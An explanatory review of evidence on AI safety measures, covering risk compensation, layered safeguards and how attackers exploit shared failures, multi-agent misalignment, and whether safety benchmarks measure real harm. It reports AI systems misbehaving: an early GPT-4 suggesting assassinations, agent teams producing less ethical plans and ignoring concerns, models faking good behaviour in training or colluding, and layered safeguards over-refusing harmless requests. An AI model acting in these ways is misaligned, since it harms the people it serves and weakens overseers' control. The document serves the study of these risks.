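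Some evidence supports Peltzman. Theodore Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, compared 2,627 American counties in 1970 and 1980 and found no significant effect of the safety devices on deaths. He took this as some support for Peltzman, though a study can miss a real benefit, as the Oregon lottery showed. In stock car racing, a mandatory head and neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased accidents per race, according to research quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023).

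Peltzman now calls his paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it. He has never advised against wearing a seat belt. He says his critics accept that drivers respond to safety rules and dispute only how much. Some response is hard to deny. The economist Armen Alchian predicted that drivers would tailgate much less if every steering wheel had a spear pointed at the driver's heart.

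### What seat belt laws did

In December 1984, New York became the first American state to require people to wear seat belts, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had done so. Because the states acted at different times, Cohen and Einav could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Their 2003 paper, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, uses data on belt use and deaths from 1983 to 1997.

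The effect of seat belts on deaths is hard to measure because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. In a simple comparison, states with higher belt use had more deaths. Cohen and Einav controlled for permanent differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year, and used only the changes in belt use caused by mandatory belt laws. These laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt ("primary" enforcement), and by about 11 points where they could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else ("secondary" enforcement).

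Greater seat belt use reduced deaths inside cars but had no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom belts can affect only by changing how people drive. This is the most direct evidence against Peltzman's claim that riskier driving almost completely offsets the safety gain, although he studied devices in cars, not laws requiring people to wear seat belts.

The laws still saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the government's figure was 5,536. A simple calculation gives a number close to the government's. Laboratory evidence suggested that belts prevent 40 to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. If the figure is 45% for all occupants, and everyone is equally likely to crash, the proportional fall in occupant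 deaths is

0.45 × (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.45 × 0.68) ≈ 14%,

or about 5,000 of the roughly 35,000 occupant deaths a year.

One likely reason for the gap is that cautious people obey the law first, and they have fewer crashes in which a belt could protect them. Some belted drivers may also have taken risks that endangered mainly themselves and their passengers, which would not show up in pedestrian deaths. Cohen and Einav checked a smaller dataset of accident counts and again found no significant sign of riskier driving. But these state counts are unreliable, so some compensation may have gone unnoticed.

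*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws with primary enforcement reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, and the main estimates again showed no effect on deaths outside cars. A few alternative estimates fit risk compensation. For example, with more weight on populous states, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Overall, the seat belt evidence suggests that risk compensation cancelled only part of the benefit, if any.

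### Do people check AI less when it is better?

For AI, the closest equivalent of the driver is a user deciding how carefully to check an answer. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its answers wrong and its user catches 60% of those errors, so the user accepts a wrong answer 4% of the time. If a safety technique halves the error rate to 5%, the user would have to catch only 20% of errors to cancel the gain. A user who originally caught fewer than half of the errors could stop checking altogether and still accept fewer wrong answers than before.

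This calculation assumes that users keep asking the same sorts of questions. If people start relying on the system for medical or legal decisions because it seems more accurate, each remaining error could do more harm.

Experiments show that people rely more on systems they believe are accurate. In 2019 Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach gave people different accuracy figures for a model that predicted the outcomes of speed dates. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people then observed affected how much they trusted the model.

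Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested the effect on professional work in a 2022 experiment with 181 recruiters. Recruiters with a better AI system spent less time on job applications and followed its recommendations more automatically than those with a worse one. Their assessments were also less accurate, so in this case the loss of attention outweighed the benefit of better advice.

Evidence on newer chatbots is less direct. In a 2025 survey of 319 office and professional workers, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues found that people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. The survey can't show that confidence caused the difference, since people may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought.

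All three studies concern accuracy or confidence in that accuracy. None described a system to people as "safe", a vaguer word that might lead them to trust it in areas the safety work didn't cover.

### A model of the developer's choice

There is no equivalent of the seat belt data for developers, so the case that they compensate for risk rests on models and arguments. A simple model shows when a developer would offset a safety gain partly, fully or more than fully.

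Outsiders first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, how capable a system to release or how widely to release it. At C = 0 there is no risk of catastrophe. Above that, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is

P = e^(−C/S).

More capability lowers this probability and more safety work raises it. If the developer doubles C after S doubles, the risk stays the same.

The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and a safe outcome at C + k, with C measured in units of benefit to the developer. The constant k is the value it places on life without the risky system, compared with a catastrophe. It chooses C to maximise its expected payoff:

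P × (C + k).

Raising C slightly increases the payoff from a safe outcome by a proportion of 1/(C + k) per unit and lowers the chance of that outcome by a proportion of 1/S per unit. The developer raises C until these proportions are equal, which happens at C = S − k. Substituting this value into the formula for P gives a survival probability of e^(k/S − 1). If S is less than k, the developer chooses C = 0 instead.

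The table shows what happens when safety work doubles from S = 2 to S = 4, for three values of k.

| | k = 1 | k = 0 | k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability chosen, before and after | 1, then 3 | 2, then 4 | 3, then 5 |
| Risk of catastrophe before | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| Risk after, if capability did not change | 22% | 39% | 53% |
| Risk after the developer responds | 53% | 63% | 71% |
| Offset | More than full | Full | Partial |

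Most plausibly, k is positive, meaning that the developer prefers life without the system to a catastrophe. With k = 1, keeping capability at 1 after the safety improvement gives an expected payoff of 0.78 × 2 = 1.56, while raising it to 3 gives 0.47 × 4 = 1.89. The developer therefore raises capability and accepts a higher risk than before. The offset is partial only if k is negative, meaning that the developer considers life without the system worse than a catastrophe.

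Safety work can raise total risk if it leads people to use a technology much more, as happened in aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

The offset shrinks once the developer has little to gain from more capability. Suppose that, with k = 1, capability above 3 brings no further benefit. When S doubles again, from 4 to 8, the developer stays at 3 and the risk falls from 53% to 31%. Modern airlines also have little to gain from reckless flying, which would save passengers only a few minutes. But a racing driver can win by going slightly faster, which may explain why compensation seems larger in stock car racing than on ordinary roads.

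Safety gains may not lead AI developers to take more risk, because fear of catastrophe may not be holding them back much. If they are already releasing the most capable systems they can, they have no caution left to relax, and safety work lowers the risk. Much safety research also helps people see how large the risk is, which could make the least cautious developer more careful.

The objection is reasonable, but developers may hold back models more often as systems become more dangerous. Anthropic has promised to delay some models under certain conditions, and Moonshot may have been willing to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro only because it had removed the hacking material. In such cases, a better safety technique could lead a developer to release a model sooner.

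The numbers also depend on the formula for P, in which safety work lets the developer add capability without adding risk. Safety work that made less capable systems safer but did little for the most capable ones would give a developer less reason to build a more capable system.

### Safer products, faster deployment

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe several ways that alignment work could increase risk. They think such work can be very beneficial overall if funders guard against these problems. They offer arguments and examples but don't measure how large the problems are.

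Safety work may speed up AI progress, because the same technique often makes a model both safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, can teach it to refuse harmful requests and also to write better summaries. Customers will pay more for a better product, and the developer can spend the money on training a more capable model. Developers can also use better models in their own research. However, companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models useful, so safety funding may add little to the speed of progress.

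A second problem is that a developer bears only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose releasing a model would be worth $1 billion to its developer and $9 billion to everyone else, while a disaster would cost the developer $10 billion and society as a whole $1,000 billion. The developer expects to gain from a release if the risk of disaster is below 10%, but society expects to gain only if it is below 1%. Guest and colleagues call the range in between a "dangerous valley".

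At a risk of 20%, the developer keeps the model private. If safety work lowers the risk to 5%, the developer releases it, and society's expected loss is $40 billion (a 5% chance of a $1,000 billion harm, minus a $10 billion benefit). Lowering the risk further to 0.5% gives society an expected gain of $5 billion. The harm therefore comes from stopping the safety work too early, or from letting the developer alone decide when to release. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, which would let a regulator block a release whose risks outweigh its benefits to society.

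The developer may also misjudge the risk. In the model above with k = 1, a developer that believes S is 4 when it is really 2 chooses a capability of 3. It expects a 53% chance of catastrophe but faces a 78% chance. Guest and colleagues warn that safety work can create this false confidence if it only makes a system look safe, or if it works on today's systems but not on later ones.

Alignment can also help someone with bad aims. For example, a government that wants to use AI for mass surveillance would find a system more useful if it reliably followed the government's intentions. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal" problem, where the principal is whoever the system is aligned with.

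OpenAI had trained an early version of GPT-4 to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as an activist who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some. OpenAI had no plan to release that version. The episode is evidence that training for helpfulness alone can aid misuse, but it doesn't show how often aligned systems help people do harm.

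### Does postponing a failure make it worse?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more radical argument about delay. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb high enough that the fall could kill her, so it would be kinder to refuse.

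Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

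Cappelen and colleagues present, as a puzzle, an argument that we should not adopt safety measures that make later failures more dangerous. They exempt ordinary precautions that don't have this effect, such as sterilising surgical instruments.

An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that protection depends on fallible people and devices, and that achieving near-perfect safety takes far more precision than causing damage. Even if protection and danger grew at the same pace, a temporary lapse in protection would do more harm later than earlier.

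Others accept that failures will happen but challenge the second premise by proposing to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such measures can keep up with very powerful AI, and warn that the measures may also delay failures. They concede that handles on the rock face could be worthwhile if the handles both helped the climber up and let her slow her fall, even though she would fall from a greater height.

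A third reply is that counting only the first failure is misleading. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can protect only the village. Protecting it makes the first successful attack larger, but saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree that we should save the village if the other attacks are certain to happen anyway. But they say that later AI disasters are not certain, and that an early one might lead people to take precautions that prevent them.

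Learning from failure is therefore crucial to the argument, and there is some reason to think that people learn from small failures. In 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot that behaved in plainly misaligned ways, which made more people aware of misalignment without doing much harm. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been better off because Microsoft had not fixed the chatbot before releasing it.

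But that chatbot did not kill 10,000 people, and Cappelen and colleagues themselves doubt that people can learn from AI failures fast enough to keep up with AI's growing power. If they are right, an early disaster offers little protection against a later one. An AI company also still has its models after an accident, unlike the climber, who starts again from the ground after a fall. Unless people stop or slow down because of the accident, refusing a safety measure may cause an early disaster without preventing the later one.

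## What happens when several safety techniques are combined?

Most AI companies use several safety techniques at once. They may train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter that checks its answers, and have staff investigate suspicious accounts. Even if each technique passes its own test, their combined protection depends on whether they fail in the same situations and whether one changes how another works.

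### The case for layers

Defence in depth means using several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. AI developers have adopted it because every known technique has gaps, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). For example, attackers who write inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards still succeed about half the time when given ten tries, though their success rate has been falling.

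The update describes four layers. Developers first train the model to behave well, then add filters to the product, then monitor what happens after release, for instance with watermarks that help investigators trace AI-generated content. The fourth layer is society's ability to resist harm and recover from it. The update compares the layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but harm gets through only if the holes line up.

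*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much combining techniques could reduce risk. Suppose ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent. The chance that all ten fail at once is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. But if the techniques always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and nine of the ten add nothing. A single technique that fails 1% of the time would then be safer than all ten combined.

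### One condition that defeats every layer

Real protections usually fall between these extremes. In a common-cause failure, one condition makes several protections fail at once. The theft of a model's weights is an example, because the thief escapes the developer's filters and monitoring and can retrain the model, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues report that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make a model "unlearn" harmful abilities.

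Even a rare common cause can matter a great deal. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time, and a shared condition that defeats every layer occurs 2% of the time. The layers' other failures are independent. For a layer to fail 10% of the time overall, its chance of failing when the shared condition is absent must be

q = (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98 ≈ 0.082.

The chance that all n layers fail is then

0.02 + 0.98 × qⁿ.

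| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Like the other three, the fourth layer stops 90% of attacks in its own test. But of 10,000 attacks, the first three let through about 205, and the fourth stops only five of those.

Two other changes would help far more. If developers halved the frequency of the shared condition to 1%, all three layers would fail together about 1.07% of the time, even if each layer's own failure rate stayed at 10%. Alternatively, adding a fourth layer that fails half the time, for reasons unrelated to the shared condition, would lower the joint failure rate from 2.05% to 1.03%. A layer with a much worse test score can therefore reduce joint failures much more than a better-scoring layer that fails under the shared condition.

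### How much do real safeguards overlap?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect of combining safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they happen. Yang used 560 proposed actions that a safeguard ought to block. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that match dangerous patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models acting as judges.

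Two of the judges, both Anthropic models, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their failures had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both judges. The actual figure was 5.2%, so when one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. The rules alone missed 13.4%, slightly more than either judge, but the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

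Yang also tried improving the rules by adding another set. This cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, which would have looked like a clear success in a test of the rules alone, but the added rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

A layer's value can also depend on what happens after it flags an action. One judge seemed to catch 21 actions that three others had missed, but for eight of them it had only requested human review. If nobody does that review, the count falls to 13.

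The results favour mixing different kinds of safeguard, but there were too few joint failures to show that rules and judges fail independently. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they were not written for. Yang can't determine how much of the overlap in the judges' failures comes from a shared weakness and how much from some actions being hard to recognise. Estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

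### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai asked the same question about alignment techniques for future, more capable AI. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions that might cause failure, and used published research to judge which conditions threaten each technique.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: reinforcement learning from human feedback, a version that replaces the human ratings with an AI's, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

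The other four are less established as ways of aligning leading models:

- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and the results are used to train a stronger one.
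- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

The table gives Dung and Mai's judgements.

| Condition | Techniques it threatens, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | 6 |
| AI ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | 4, and 1 unclear |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | 4 |
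| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly | 4 |
| Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3, and 1 unclear |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the technique's cost | 2, and 1 unclear |

The three techniques that are easy to adopt share the same five weaknesses, and two of them are also vulnerable to collusion. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than if their weaknesses were different. Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from these three, and Scientist AI is the only one of the seven techniques that doesn't depend on how alignment training carries over to new situations. But companies might not use either one, because both would probably reduce performance too much or need too much human labour.

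Debate and representation engineering look promising as a pair because only one condition in the table clearly threatens both. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice and whether developers can combine it with current training.

Dung and Mai's analysis is based on judgement, without any measurement. It counts likely and unlikely conditions equally, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, iterated amplification is listed in its table as safe from deception and collusion but described in its text as possibly prone to both. Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They also left out filters and monitoring, which may have quite different weaknesses. Their work is most useful as a list of suspected overlaps for others to test.

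### Attackers can look for the holes

The worked example treats failures as a matter of chance, but an attacker can search for the condition that defeats every layer. An attacker who knows how to produce it gets through all three layers every time, rather than 2.05% of the time. Even without that knowledge, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a separate 2.05% chance of success, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of getting through at least once, compared with about 10% if the layers failed independently.

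Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, draw on earlier work by Littlewood and Strigini, who argued that in security the adversary is itself the common cause. They give a formula for the chance that two layers both fail on the same input:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' separate failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is zero if the failures are independent. For Yang's two judges, ρ is about 0.43. Even with a positive correlation, the second layer helps whenever it blocks something the first lets through.

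Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on a small open model, using automated attacks designed to beat each one. They then compared which harmful requests got past each safeguard. For every pair of safeguards, they could not distinguish the overlap from the overlap between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. This is partly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard.

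A safeguard's measured strength also depended on the type of attack. The only safeguard that blocked most of the first attack let through 3% of attempts, but it let through 19% under a second kind of attack that used a thirtieth of the search effort. Layers also hinder honest users. The full set of safeguards refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate tests. These figures come from an old, weakly protected model and shouldn't be read as estimates for today's commercial systems. But they show why developers need to test the whole system against several kinds of attack before relying on its layers.

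### When one defence weakens another

Techniques can also interact, so their combined effect differs from what their separate effects predict. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed these interactions in machine learning, mainly for classifiers, which sort things such as images into categories. They found that a defence against one risk often raises or lowers another risk.

In adversarial training, for example, developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. This makes the model harder to fool, but it also makes it easier for an outsider to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That could reveal that someone has a certain illness or uses a dating app. A test of how easily attackers can fool the model would show the improvement but not the added privacy risk.

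Duddu and colleagues suggest that many of these interactions arise because defences change how much a model memorises. Differential privacy, for instance, adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. Some watermarks, however, rely on the model memorising a few unusual examples that its owner can later use to prove ownership. Strong privacy protection is therefore likely to weaken such a watermark.

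The researchers used their explanation to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and experiments confirmed both. These results support the explanation but don't show that it covers every case, and large chatbots may behave differently from classifiers. The general problem does occur in language models, so Chen and colleagues guarded against it when they tried to fix ten failures at once.

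### A safety instruction that may have backfired in Japanese

The effect of a safety technique can also depend on the language it is used in. Fukui (2026) reports in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that the same safety instruction made groups of AI agents behave better in English and worse in Japanese, a result he calls "alignment backfire".

Fukui ran 150 simulations with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In each, ten agents played residents of a facility where an authority figure put them under growing pressure, including sexual coercion. Fukui instructed some, all or none of the agents to refuse harmful or coercive situations and protect vulnerable people. He scored each group on an index of "collective pathology", which rises with sexual content and private monologue and falls with protective language.

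He later repeated the comparison with two other models. The table shows the change in the index, in standard deviations, when all ten agents had the instruction instead of none. Negative numbers mean better behaviour.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) |

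Fukui thinks the instruction failed in Japanese because it produced the wrong kind of protective language. About 89% of the protective remarks in Japanese were appeals to group harmony, such as urging everyone to support each other, compared with 41% in English. These appeals don't confront the person doing harm. But their share in Japanese was just as high without the instruction, so the instruction seems to have added more remarks of the same kind.

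He also tried to fix the problem by adding a second instruction, to address people individually by name. The agents used names more often, but their scores didn't improve.

The evidence for harm is weak. The first study was exploratory, with only 15 runs per condition, and the Japanese result was only just significant (p = 0.038). Neither of the other models showed the reversal, but they may not have been a fair test because the instruction did not increase their protective language. The index relies on counting words and formatting, and refusal rates suggest the opposite effect. When the authority figure ordered silence, Japanese-speaking Llama agents refused 74% of the time with the instruction and 52% without it. The paper is inconsistent about whether the Japanese groups received the instruction in Japanese or in English.

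The study better supports a more modest conclusion, that a benefit in English may not carry over to other languages. In a larger set of simulations with Llama in 16 languages, the instruction helped as expected in eight and had no effect or did harm in the other eight.

### Can safe agents make an unsafe group?

Combining AI agents raises a similar problem to combining safeguards. Two agents that each pass a test alone may still leak sensitive data together.

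Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this. If a forbidden result requires two abilities, such as reading customer records and sending emails, two agents with one ability each will pass separate safety checks but can produce the result together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different mathematical model. As Spera acknowledges, computer security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The proofs show that separate checks can't guarantee a safe group, but not how often groups do harm.

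Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. Many of the tasks came from real enforcement cases. One task was to plan how to raise a regional bank's profits, something a real lender had done through discriminatory lending.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters gave the teams' consulting proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in the automated scores.

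The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split the work into narrow pieces, and agents working on one piece, such as a financial projection, tended not to consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents raised concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consulting tasks and in a medical task, but remained just as large in a task about recommending news. The researchers found no consistent gap with OpenAI's GPT models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that none of the group studies it reviews established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Working in a group may therefore have exposed flaws the agents already had.

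*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, a 2026 study of groups of identical agents, found that a group could settle on an opinion its agents would not normally choose if enough of them held it at the start. Whether this happened depended on the model and the topic.

### A combination that worked better than its parts

*Aligning AI Teams* looked for ways to make teams of AI agents as safe as single agents. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose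 between safety and cost.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. But in a news recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted the team's behaviour from the model's general ability or from one task.

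The sepsis task seems to have gone wrong mainly because nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Team members were less likely than a single agent to test it from end to end, notice the missed patients and try to fix the problem. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. However, an AI model identified the behaviours from transcripts, and the link was weaker in the news task.

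Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Two other measures worked better. A written safety specification raised the share of cases caught by 15 percentage points on average, and putting one agent in charge of safety raised it by 26. Using both raised it by 32 points, more than either alone but less than the sum of their separate effects.

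Combining the two measures may have helped because they seem to work in different ways. The safety lead got the team to test the program and fix the problems it found, while the specification apparently made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. However, a more cautious program treats more patients and costs more. The study used only Claude models.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations test how agents behave together, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. Such testing is easiest when one organisation controls all the agents and can appoint a safety lead. *Worse Together* (2026) points out that agents belonging to different people may share a computing cluster or a code repository, possibly with conflicting goals. These groups can form without planning and may have no leader to put in charge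 of safety.

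## Do safety tests measure the harm they stand for?

A test that counts refused requests measures a surrogate endpoint, meaning a stand-in for harm. A better refusal rate lowers risk only if harm also falls, and researchers usually assume that it does. Cardiologists once made a similar assumption when they expected drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to prevent deaths, but a trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

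### The drugs that steadied the heartbeat

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a paper on industry influence in drug research, explains that doctors worried about these beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives.

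The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. Its patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only those whose extra beats decreased entered the main comparison. The drugs had therefore already passed their own test in every patient in that comparison.

The researchers then randomly gave 755 patients encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

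A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early because of extra deaths. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the patients on active drugs had about as many rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply as the other patients, but these events were more often fatal in the patients on active drugs.

CAST doesn't show that these drugs are dangerous for everyone, because a surrogate can fail in one group of patients and work in another. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that few CAST patients had received the procedures now commonly used to restore blood flow after a heart attack. It also objects that guidelines extended the warning to other heart conditions without relevant data.

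### What a good surrogate needs

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave a strict definition. A surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. A simple equation shows why prediction alone is not enough:

change in harm = β × (change in the surrogate) + δ

Here β is how much harm changes when the surrogate changes, and δ is the treatment's effect on harm that doesn't go through the surrogate. Extra beats predicted death, so β looked large. But the drugs could also cause fatal rhythms, and this δ outweighed any benefit. The true β may also have been small, if extra beats were mostly a sign of a badly damaged heart rather than a cause of death.

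Nobody can observe δ directly, so medical researchers compare many trials to see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. Blood pressure does fairly well on this check, since several kinds of drug have lowered both blood pressure and the number of strokes.

AI safety researchers have hardly begun to make such comparisons. In the review by Yu and colleagues, only 79 of 210 safety benchmarks explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard, and such a tie is much weaker support than evidence about outcomes. Without evidence about outcomes, how far a test's score can stand in for harm depends largely on four choices in the test's design.

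### Is it a safety score or a capability score?

A safety benchmark may mainly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*, using 26 chat models. They collected each model's scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that best separates the models. This sum, the "capabilities score", captured about 71% of the variation between models.

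For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means more capable models always score as safer, and −100% means the reverse. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. They treated anything below 40% as low.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
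|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work and report progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". Small technical choices can decide whether a benchmark closely tracks capability. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Another measure, which leaves out the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy, had the 20% correlation in the table.

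Greater capability can itself make a model safer. A model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers, which benefits patients whether or not the improvement came from safety work. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with capability, but argue that overall risk may not fall, because the same models become better at helping with weapons. They advise safety researchers to focus on problems that larger models won't solve anyway.

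Both sides have a point. A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still show whether a new model gives fewer harmful medical answers than the old one, but the correlation is a good reason to doubt that a safety technique caused the improvement. The criticism also applies mainly to comparisons between different models. When researchers test one model with and without a technique, and check that its general abilities haven't changed, capability can't explain much of the difference. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers often abandon such good practice once a benchmark becomes popular.

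More recently, in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They found that how closely benchmark scores track capability depends on how the benchmark is scored. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model whether recorded agent behaviour was unsafe. The correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 for a score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of harmless records the model recognised as harmless.

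R-Judge's main score has a worse problem. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 score is

2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69,

which beats five of the 21 real models.

Three of the benchmarks had results for the same 18 models, and they ranked the models differently. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. A model can do well on AgentHarm by refusing the task or by being unable to finish it, and the score doesn't separate the two. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues,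 2026) also found no evidence of agreement between the rankings of 12 models on four benchmarks. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

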